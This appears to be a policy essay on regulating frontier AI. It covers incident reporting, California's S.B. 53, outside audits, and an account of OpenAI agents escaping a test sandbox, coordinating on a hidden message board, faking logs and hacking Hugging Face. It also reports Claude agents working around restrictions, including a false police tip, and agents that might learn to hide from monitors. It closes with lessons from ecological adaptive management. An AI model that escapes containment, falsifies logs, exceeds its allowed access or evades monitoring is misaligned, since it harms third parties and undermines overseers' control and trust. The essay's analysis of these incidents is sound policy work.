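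NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots in the United States since 1976, because they were reluctant to admit mistakes to the aviation regulator, which could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, and NASA removes the names before it shares the lesson. The reports are good for finding hazards that nobody had thought of, but they can't show how common a hazard is, since nobody knows how many pilots stayed silent.

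Near misses are statistically attractive because comparing rules by them takes little data. If developers average 20 near misses a year each under one rule and 10 under another, a calculation like the one above gives a requirement of only about two and a half developer-years under each rule. Ten developers, split evenly between the rules, could provide the data in six months.

Using near misses to compare laws assumes that they are separate events, which may not be true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the open internet. Because the cases share this origin, they are closer to one event than to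 four for the purpose of comparing laws.

The calculation also assumes that companies report the same share of near misses under different rules. Suppose a law halves the true number of near misses, from 20 a year to 10, but also persuades companies to report four-fifths of them instead of one-fifth. Reports would rise from 4 to 8 a year, and someone who looked only at the reports would probably conclude that the law had doubled the danger.

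Even a complete count of incidents is hard to interpret. March, Sproull and Tamuz observe that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a threat and that pilots can prevent them. Similarly, a developer that catches a misbehaving agent after ten minutes has shown that its agents can misbehave and that its monitoring worked that time.

Time to detection, the interval between an incident and its discovery, is a flawed way to measure monitoring alone, because a developer that never looked for incidents would have a better detection time and a lower incident count than one that did. Anthropic found the first three of its four cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models had done). It came across the fourth, which dated from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers. That discovery added an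 incident to the company's count and seven months to its worst detection time. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

A fairer comparison would have the same outsiders search every company's logs in the same way. A pilot in early 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was a step towards this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all chose to take part.

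### What the first laws have produced

Ten months after S.B. 53 took effect, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to implement it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law mainly as a way to generate evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning behind them, and gives public bodies some means of checking. What California learns can inform later laws, including federal ones. They warn that early decisions, such as how much detail a safety framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports, will shape for years what the state can find out.

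By this standard, the law has produced something, but not yet evidence about safety. According to Mission Local, Newsom's own officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the law, so the best-known incident of the year was not added to the state's count. Singer and colleagues themselves say California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Published frameworks have been more informative, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. In February, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking S.B. 53 (Fortune, 2026). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" cyber risk level in OpenAI's framework, and that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted the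 wording was "ambiguous".

The second accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 or for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level. According to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law.

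If the accusation is right, the law has exposed a broken promise that nobody could have enforced a year earlier. That wouldn't show that Astra was dangerous, or that a model with all four tiers filled in would have been safe. A clean record wouldn't prove much either, because the company writes its own promises.

The quality of a framework is hard to use as a measure, because precise promises deserve a better grade but are also easier to break in public. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from August 2025, before S.B. 53 took effect. xAI had adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, reasoning that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If xAI had only promised to "take honesty seriously", it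 would not have had to explain the score.

Legal penalties may therefore push companies towards weaker promises. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the reply of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as a defence of the change on grounds of flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that the company had supported S.B. 53 and argued for a stronger version. A company may want a strict law and still be careful about what it can be fined for. This weakens what seems the most direct evidence that a law works, a change in company behaviour after it passes, because the change may be in what lawyers allow the company to write down.

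### What outside reviewers can add

Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports, and these reviews give some idea of what the Illinois auditors might find. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It raised its rating of the risk that models in high-stakes settings will pursue aims their developer did not intend (misalignment) from "very low" to "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Readers can't tell from the higher rating alone whether the models became more dangerous or the company became more candid.

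In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low is the most useful part of the review, because it stops applying as the models improve, and an audit that recorded only the conclusion would have left it out.

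In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access in November, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason,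 and it may be a safety reason, but the redactions still leave officials in another state with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

An audit can also be favourable because the auditor had poor access or relied on the company's own tests. If an outsider reruns those tests, the new audit has the same weaknesses. One is that models can recognise when they are being tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

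### Should governments wait for proof?

Singer and colleagues use the name "evidence dilemma" for the choice between entrenching bad policies by acting early and leaving society exposed by waiting.

Many people have answered that governments should wait, at least before doing anything drastic. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he wrote that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" against it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. They think estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. The fair worry behind all this is that a government could justify almost any restriction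 by imagining a bad enough outcome.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Harms that are hard to measure attract less research, and unprecedented harms have left no record. Industries have exploited such gaps before. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about smoking urged it to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. The complaint is legitimate, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

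They propose regulating the process first. Before governments know enough to forbid anything, they could require developers to document, test and report, much as a nutrition label makes a food company disclose what is in the packet without limiting what it can sell. They list 15 goals for this kind of regulation and find that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including China, the EU and the United States, could do more to meet them.

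The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani objected to governments committing to too much on too little evidence, and a duty to publish commits them to very little. Bommasani and colleagues also accepted history, modelling and simulation as evidence in their 2025 report for California, so they were not asking governments to wait for deaths before acting.

The arithmetic supports Casper and colleagues' point that anyone who demands a measured difference in catastrophe rates before supporting a rule is asking for evidence that will not exist for centuries. But supporters of a strict rule cannot produce that evidence either, so they should not claim that their rule is proven. The standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Modest evidence should therefore be enough for a reporting duty. A long ban on releasing models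 needs a stronger case, though the standard should be lower if a release could not be reversed.

Process rules can reveal a danger without obliging anybody to stop, and a company or a legislature can always ask for one more study. Governments could limit this by deciding in advance which finding would lead to which restriction, but they would still have to expect arguments about whether that finding had been made. For example, Anthropic had set its own early-warning threshold for automated research, and METR, even with extensive non-public data, could say only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed it.

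## What did the incidents of 2026 teach, and is there still time to rehearse?

A government that cannot wait for proof can still practise while AI failures are small. Officials can find out whether companies report failures, whether investigators can get the records they need, and whether legislators can fix a rule that did not work. Working through these problems on minor incidents should leave the rules in better order for an incident that could do serious harm. The accident at Three Mile Island gave nuclear regulators a somewhat similar opportunity.

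This rehearsal argument holds only if governments notice the small failures and act on them, the small failures resemble the large ones, and there is enough time between the two. In 2026, AI developers gave governments many small failures to practise on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, to get an accurate result. The models were running as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they had been told to hack but not to "leave the building". They got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had reasoned that it might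 hold the answers to the test.

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, and most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board inside OpenAI's systems and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They also faked parts of their activity logs.

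The damage was small, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with the public models on its site. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

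Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the system was its own. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but it has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

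The fullest accounts came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access only to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An air-crash investigator would not accept such limits from an airline. Still, no law required OpenAI to give the researchers any access.

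### A report that nobody had to make

California's S.B. 53 had been in force for six months when the attack took place. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

That left the law's provision on models that deceive their developers, which does not apply to tests designed to elicit the deception. KQED reads the law as excluding evaluations like OpenAI's. That seems arguable, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not to elicit faked logs. The faked logs might so have counted, if they also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his answer sixteen days before the outside researchers published their findings.

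The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since too many trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find. But this was the most serious publicly known incident of its kind, and officials have nothing to practise on if the threshold excludes it.

Other wordings would have given different results:

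| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report the attack? |
|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | No, according to the state |
| New York and Illinois laws, from January 2027 | Probably not, because they use California's definition |
| New York's RAISE bill before the amendments | Perhaps, if the attack was evidence of "an increased risk of critical harm" |
| S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed | Yes, in its sponsor's view |
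| EU code of practice | Probably, within five days, if its duties reach a model still in internal testing |
| FRONTIER Act, still a bill | Yes, because it covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt |

The American wordings most likely to have covered the attack are in a bill that a governor vetoed, a text that New York's legislators replaced, and a bill that Congress has not passed.

Scott Wiener, who sponsored both California bills, told KQED in July that he still thought S.B. 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that critics who had dismissed people like him as "doomers" had been wrong. He believes S.B. 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode says the mandatory audits and precautions in S.B. 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimates that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead.

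They may be right about reporting. It is harder to judge whether S.B. 1047 would have prevented the incident, because no company ever had to comply with it, and an auditor might have passed a test environment whose flaw nobody knew about. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom to intervene, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he believes caused the incident. In 2024 the eight had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", which is harder to defend now.

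### Who corrected what

OpenAI had lobbied against S.B. 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) quotes wording that would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

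The word "could" would bring in near misses, but "third party" narrows the proposal again. California alleges that in another incident OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. An attack like that might not count if no outsider's data were at risk, though it would be at least as useful a warning as the attack on Hugging Face.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller companies may find such costs harder to bear. The suspected motive is a reason to check the proposed wording carefully, but the gap in the law exists regardless of why OpenAI raised it.

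The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended. On the last day, legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy. Newsom signed two, A.B. 1405 and S.B. 813, that set up a system of state-recognised AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Legislators do not appear to have changed S.B. 53's definition of an incident during the session.

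State attorneys general moved faster, using laws they already had. On 3 August fifteen states, led by Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November.

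The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on S.B. 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

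California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had published its own report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

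The state has not yet proved its allegations, but if the figure of 80 incidents is right, an investigation under old laws has revealed more about the scale of the problem than the reporting law written for it. The penalties, however, would total only $400,000 if a court counted each incident as one violation, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. A court could count violations differently, perhaps by the number of customers misled, and any order to change how OpenAI runs its tests might matter more than the money.

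OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes. If prosecutors use disclosures mainly as evidence against the companies that make them, other companies will disclose less. American aviation addresses this problem by protecting pilots who promptly report unintentional mistakes. OpenAI would be unlikely to qualify for similar protection if it knew about more than 50 further incidents and kept them secret, but a legislature could offer protection to companies that report everything.

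Meanwhile, companies are making their own reporting rules. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more demanding proposal. Companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the worst or at least review the company's investigation. The state's figures are some evidence that independence matters, because a company that chooses which incidents to publish also decides how large the problem appears.

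The AI Office's formal questions in August and Britain's October amendment to its cyber bill did not close the regulatory gap for a model that a company is still testing internally.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic, like OpenAI, was slow to notice what its agents had done. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models taking actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

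In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, which seems fair, but the delay is more worrying than the tip. An agent that can do something nobody intended on a police website, without its developer noticing for two months, could do something worse and go unnoticed for just as long. After finding the problem, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was a bigger change than any legislature had made, though the company can reverse it at any time.

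In both companies' cases, the failure was corrected fairly quickly once somebody noticed it. Detection was the weak point, and in OpenAI's case it was left to the victim. Companies changed their practices within weeks, and attorneys general began work within months. By early December, however, no American state had widened the definition that was too narrow to require a report when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. This first rehearsal exposed a gap in the rules, but it will have been of little use if the gap remains when the next incident happens.

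### Would the lessons carry over?

Many of the lessons don't depend on how capable the agents are, so governments can learn them from a fairly harmless incident. A state needs the power to demand records, a company needs to know whom to call, and an investigator should not have to bargain over which dates to examine.

Lessons about catching agents may not last as long. Suppose a developer's agents slip out of control 100 times in a year and its monitors catch 80 of the escapes. The developer retrains the models to avoid what it caught, and the next year the monitors catch only 20. If the monitors still catch four-fifths of escapes, the true number has fallen to 25. But the retraining may instead have taught the agents to hide, and there could still be 100 escapes, 80 of them missed. The developer sees the same count either way and would naturally prefer the first explanation.

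OpenAI's agents have already faked some of their logs, but they were discovered anyway because Hugging Face had its own records. A stronger agent might hide better by also tampering with the victim's records, or by choosing a victim that kept poor ones. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the monitor has the same blind spots as the model it watches, a good record with weak agents is little evidence that monitoring will work on strong ones.

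Axios reports that the researchers who investigated the attack expect better security to be insufficient on its own as agents improve. They wanted to know why the agents had behaved as they did. That behavior is harder to fix than a hole in a test environment, but fixing it is more likely to stay useful, because a patch removes only one way out. If developers could train agents not to look for a way out, the training would also help with holes that nobody has found yet.

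Small recoveries can also make people overconfident, as the successful launches before Challenger did. Something similar may have happened inside OpenAI. Calvin says the company "continued business as usual" despite red flags. If earlier escapes had done no visible harm, staff may have come to see them as a nuisance of testing rather than a warning. The outside researchers could not determine whether this happened because they had agreed not to look into it.

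The high number of failed actions could be falsely reassuring in the same way, because an attack can succeed even if most of its actions fail. A human burglar who failed thousands of times would have given up or been arrested, but an agent loses almost nothing by trying again. Hugging Face noted that such agents let an attacker test many more routes and replace failed ones much faster.

Outside the company, the reaction was mostly alarm. Fifteen states demanded answers, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security. Still, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. If escapes keep happening and keep ending well, false confidence looks like a bigger danger over the next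 few years than it was in the summer of 2026.

### A rehearsal on somebody else's stage

A deeper objection is that this was not a rehearsal, because Hugging Face, its customers and the Philadelphia police had not volunteered to take part. California argues in its complaint that people who depend on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The laboratories argument depends on whoever runs an experiment bearing its risk, and OpenAI's test stopped meeting that condition as soon as the agents left the company's network.

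Some people close to the technology think the stakes are already too high for this way of learning. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, told Mission Local that national security depends on planning the response before an attack.

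These are judgements about the future, and the known damage so far is modest. But the objection is right that nobody should arrange or tolerate more accidents for the sake of the lessons. The rehearsal argument is sound only as a reason to report and properly investigate accidents that happen anyway. It does not justify letting developers test dangerous models in insecure environments.

### How long is the window?

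The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

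The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Other evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt recounts, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. That may well be true of hospitals and law firms, but it is less reassuring about containment, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory does not need anyone to adopt it.

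None of these forecasts directly measures how much time is left to rehearse. That time runs out when a failure can become too large or too well hidden to correct, which could happen before AI outperforms human researchers or well after. It may happen early in computer security, where OpenAI had already rated Astra's abilities as "critical".

Legislatures are slow even by the standards of the longer forecasts. A California bill normally takes effect on the 1 January after the governor signs it. If legislators widened S.B. 53's definition of an incident in their 2027 session, the change would apply from January 2028, almost eighteen months after the attack on Hugging Face. California would have corrected the law once by then, and the AI Futures Project forecasts a roughly even chance that AI will already have overtaken the top experts. If AI took twenty years to do so, California would have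 time to correct the law about twenty times.

Legislators can fix the reporting rules before they decide who is right. If they widen the definition and the window turns out to be long, companies will have filed some unnecessary reports, and a later session can narrow the definition. But legislators may never get useful practice if they wait and the window turns out to be short. Stricter rules, such as a long ban on training more capable models, do more harm if the short forecasts are wrong, so the decision to adopt them depends more on which forecasts are right. California could also shorten the delay by passing an urgency bill, which needs two-thirds of both houses and takes effect as soon as it becomes law.

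## What does adaptive management of nature show about learning near a point of no return?

A legislature can revise a law every year and still learn little, because too many other things change at the same time. Ecologists had the same difficulty with rivers and fish stocks. In the 1970s some proposed adaptive management, which means managing a system as a planned series of experiments, with monitoring and revision. C. S. Holling set out the method in a book he edited in 1978, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed its mathematics in a 1986 book. Managers have since tried it often enough to show where it works, sometimes in systems that can collapse.

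### Learning by doing

From the mid-1970s, fewer and fewer of British Columbia's hatchery salmon survived at sea. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, describes two explanations. Hatcheries had been releasing more young fish, which may have overcrowded the ocean, and the ocean's temperatures and currents had changed. Both changes happened over the same years, so the records fitted either explanation. An adaptive manager would go about it roughly like this:

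1. Build a simple model of the salmon and the ocean, together with the people who know them.
2. State the rival hypotheses and what each predicts. If crowding is to blame, survival should improve when hatcheries release fewer fish. If the ocean is to blame, it should not.
3. Choose actions that tell the hypotheses apart, such as releasing many fish in some years and few in others.
4. Monitor survival for long enough to see a difference.
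5. Revise the releases and the model, and repeat.

Sometimes a model can answer part of the question without an experiment. Endangered sturgeon in the Kootenai River largely stopped producing young after the Libby Dam was built. Walters and a colleague found that the loss of backwaters would have caused the failure many years earlier than it occurred, and the loss of nutrients several years later, while lower summer flows fitted the timing. But several models often fit the same history and predict different results from a new policy, and then only an experiment can distinguish between them.

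The salmon plan is active adaptive management, because the managers choose some actions partly for what they will learn. In passive adaptive management, managers do what currently looks best, watch what happens and adjust. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) point out in *Adaptive management of biological systems* that the passive kind makes sense when more knowledge would hardly improve the results.

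The weakness of adaptive management is that managers may not be able to tell what caused the results. On the Columbia River, dam operators released more water each spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Hatcheries, habitat and survival at sea were changing too, so nobody could isolate the effect of the water. Walters suggests that the operators should have alternated between high and ordinary flows in a planned order, which would also have lost less electricity.

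### Many plans, few experiments

Over twenty years, Walters took part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted more than 100 attempts, most of which had produced no experiment.

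Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature for successes in adaptive management and found 1,336 articles on the subject in relevant fields. Only 61 claimed to describe adaptive management in action, and they covered 54 projects. Of these, 27 had published quantitative results, and 13 had compared their results with an underlying model. Most of the 13 had lasted ten years or less. Agencies may have run other projects without publishing them, but the rate of success is still low for such a popular idea. One of the best examples is the management of American waterfowl, which had run for 25 years and used competing models.

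Walters blames insufficient monitoring funds, officials who won't admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading an adaptive management programme. In an earlier paper, he argues that delay is often rational for officials, because an experiment brings complaints at once while the harm from doing nothing usually falls on a successor. Today's users also make sacrifices for knowledge that mostly helps the next generation. This is much like the problem of states waiting for their neighbours to experiment, except that here the people who benefit are in the future.

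Making adaptive management a legal duty has not solved this. California's Marine Life Protection Act required adaptive management of marine protected areas. Walters reports in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that local people and businesses took a large part in choosing the areas, but that there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to show whether any of them worked.

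In *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl use "AM-lite" to describe a passive version of adaptive management that leaves out the repeated steps needed to learn anything. American courts have overturned some of these plans and insisted on more rigorous analysis. Fischman and Ruhl think the judges understand adaptive management well, but that it fits badly with American administrative law. The law calls for transparent decisions that the public can comment on and that eventually become final, whereas adaptive managers want to keep changing them. The judges have good reason to be strict, since an agency that promises only to adjust later has committed to little.

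### Floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, in northern Arizona, holds back most of the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the Grand Canyon. It also stopped the spring floods that had piled the sand into beaches, and the beaches were wearing away. In 1996 the dam's operators released 45,000 cubic feet of water a second for a week to test whether an artificial flood would rebuild the beaches.

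The flood built new beach within days, but much of it washed away over the following months. Scientists had expected the flood to lift sand from the riverbed, but they found that much of the sand had come from the lower parts of existing sandbars. This suggested that the operators should flood the canyon after tributaries had washed in fresh sand. They tried this in 2004 and 2008, with better results where there was enough new sand, and in 2012 the government adopted a standing plan for such floods.

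The scientists at Glen Canyon Dam had no similar river to use as a comparison. Westgate and colleagues explain that they instead compare several models of the river to see which best accounts for what happened after each release of water.

The floods were less informative about wildlife. Sand moves within days, but Walters notes that populations of fish, birds and other vertebrates usually take at least a decade or two to respond fully. Some findings also exposed disagreements that no experiment could settle. Songbirds and peregrine falcons had done well along banks that no longer flooded, so restoring the floods to help native fish might harm these birds.

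This experiment was about as safe as one on a large river can be, though. Building the dam was hard to reverse, but the operators could close the gates if a flood went badly and try again in another year.

### The northern cod

Fishing fleets took about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod from the waters off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1968, the highest catch on record. In 1977, Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, which gave it control of most of the stock. It set quotas intended to let the stock grow, and for several years government scientists reported that the stock was growing.

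They relied partly on the trawlers' catch rates, meaning how much the trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. Cod gather in dense shoals, and crews kept getting better at finding them, so catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. Walters warns that catch rates have "a nasty way of overestimating abundance", and that detailed records of the fishes' ages do not remove the error. During the 1980s, inshore fishermen complained that fewer cod were reaching them.

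In 1989 the scientists sharply lowered their estimate and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The government allowed 235,000, because thousands of jobs depended on the fish. In July 1992 it closed the commercial fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. Ministers expected the closure to last two years, but apart from some small coastal fisheries, it lasted until June 2024. The government then reopened the commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch. By then scientists had moved the stock from "critical" to "cautious", largely because a new assessment had lowered the boundary between the two categories.

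Overfishing was a major cause of the cod collapse, but researchers still disagree about how much cold water at the time and the loss of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, contributed. Experiments to separate such causes can be dangerous. Walters describes a similar dispute about Pacific halibut, where the most informative test would be to keep fishing hard while the stock declined. Canada more or less ran that test on cod by accident, and the result did not clearly separate the causes.

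Canada could have run a safer test by cutting the cod quota for a few years in the 1980s and seeing whether scientific surveys and catches near the shore improved. People would have lost jobs, but if the cut had proved unnecessary, the fish would still have been there to catch. Canada monitored the cod and revised the quotas each year, which resembled passive adaptive management, but the monitoring made the cod seem more abundant than they were.

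### Steps towards a hidden threshold

Economists have studied managers who know that there may be a point of no return but not where it is. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) imagine a policymaker who learns from each rise in temperature. If the climate doesn't tip, the policymaker learns that the new temperature is safe and that all the risk lies in going higher. But if warming crosses a tipping point and an ice sheet melts, cooling the planet again would not restore the ice within any period that matters for policy.

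Suppose that a fishery is worth 8 units at its present catch. Managers could raise the catch by up to ten steps, each worth 1 more unit, but one of the ten, equally likely to be any of them, will cross a threshold and make the fishery collapse. They would see a collapse immediately. The first step has a 10% chance of causing one. If the fishery survives, the threshold must be at one of the other nine steps, so the second step has an 11% chance. By the ninth the chance is 50%, and the tenth is certain to cause a collapse. Each safe step shows that the threshold is further on, but it also makes the next step riskier and leaves more to lose.

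A manager who plans to take n steps has a (10 − n)/10 chance of avoiding collapse and ending up with 8 + n units. If a collapse destroys the fishery, the plan is worth (8 + n)(10 − n)/10 on average. The last column shows what changes if the manager can restore the fishery for 2 units, return to the last safe catch and stay there.

| Steps planned | Chance of crossing the threshold | Average value if collapse is permanent | Average value if restoring costs 2 |
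|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 20% | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 50% | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 70% | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.7 | 10.7 |

If a collapse is permanent, the manager should take one step and stop. If the fishery were worth 10 units to begin with, even that step would be a mistake. If the manager can restore the fishery after a collapse, the manager should plan on seven steps, although they will probably cross the threshold on the way.

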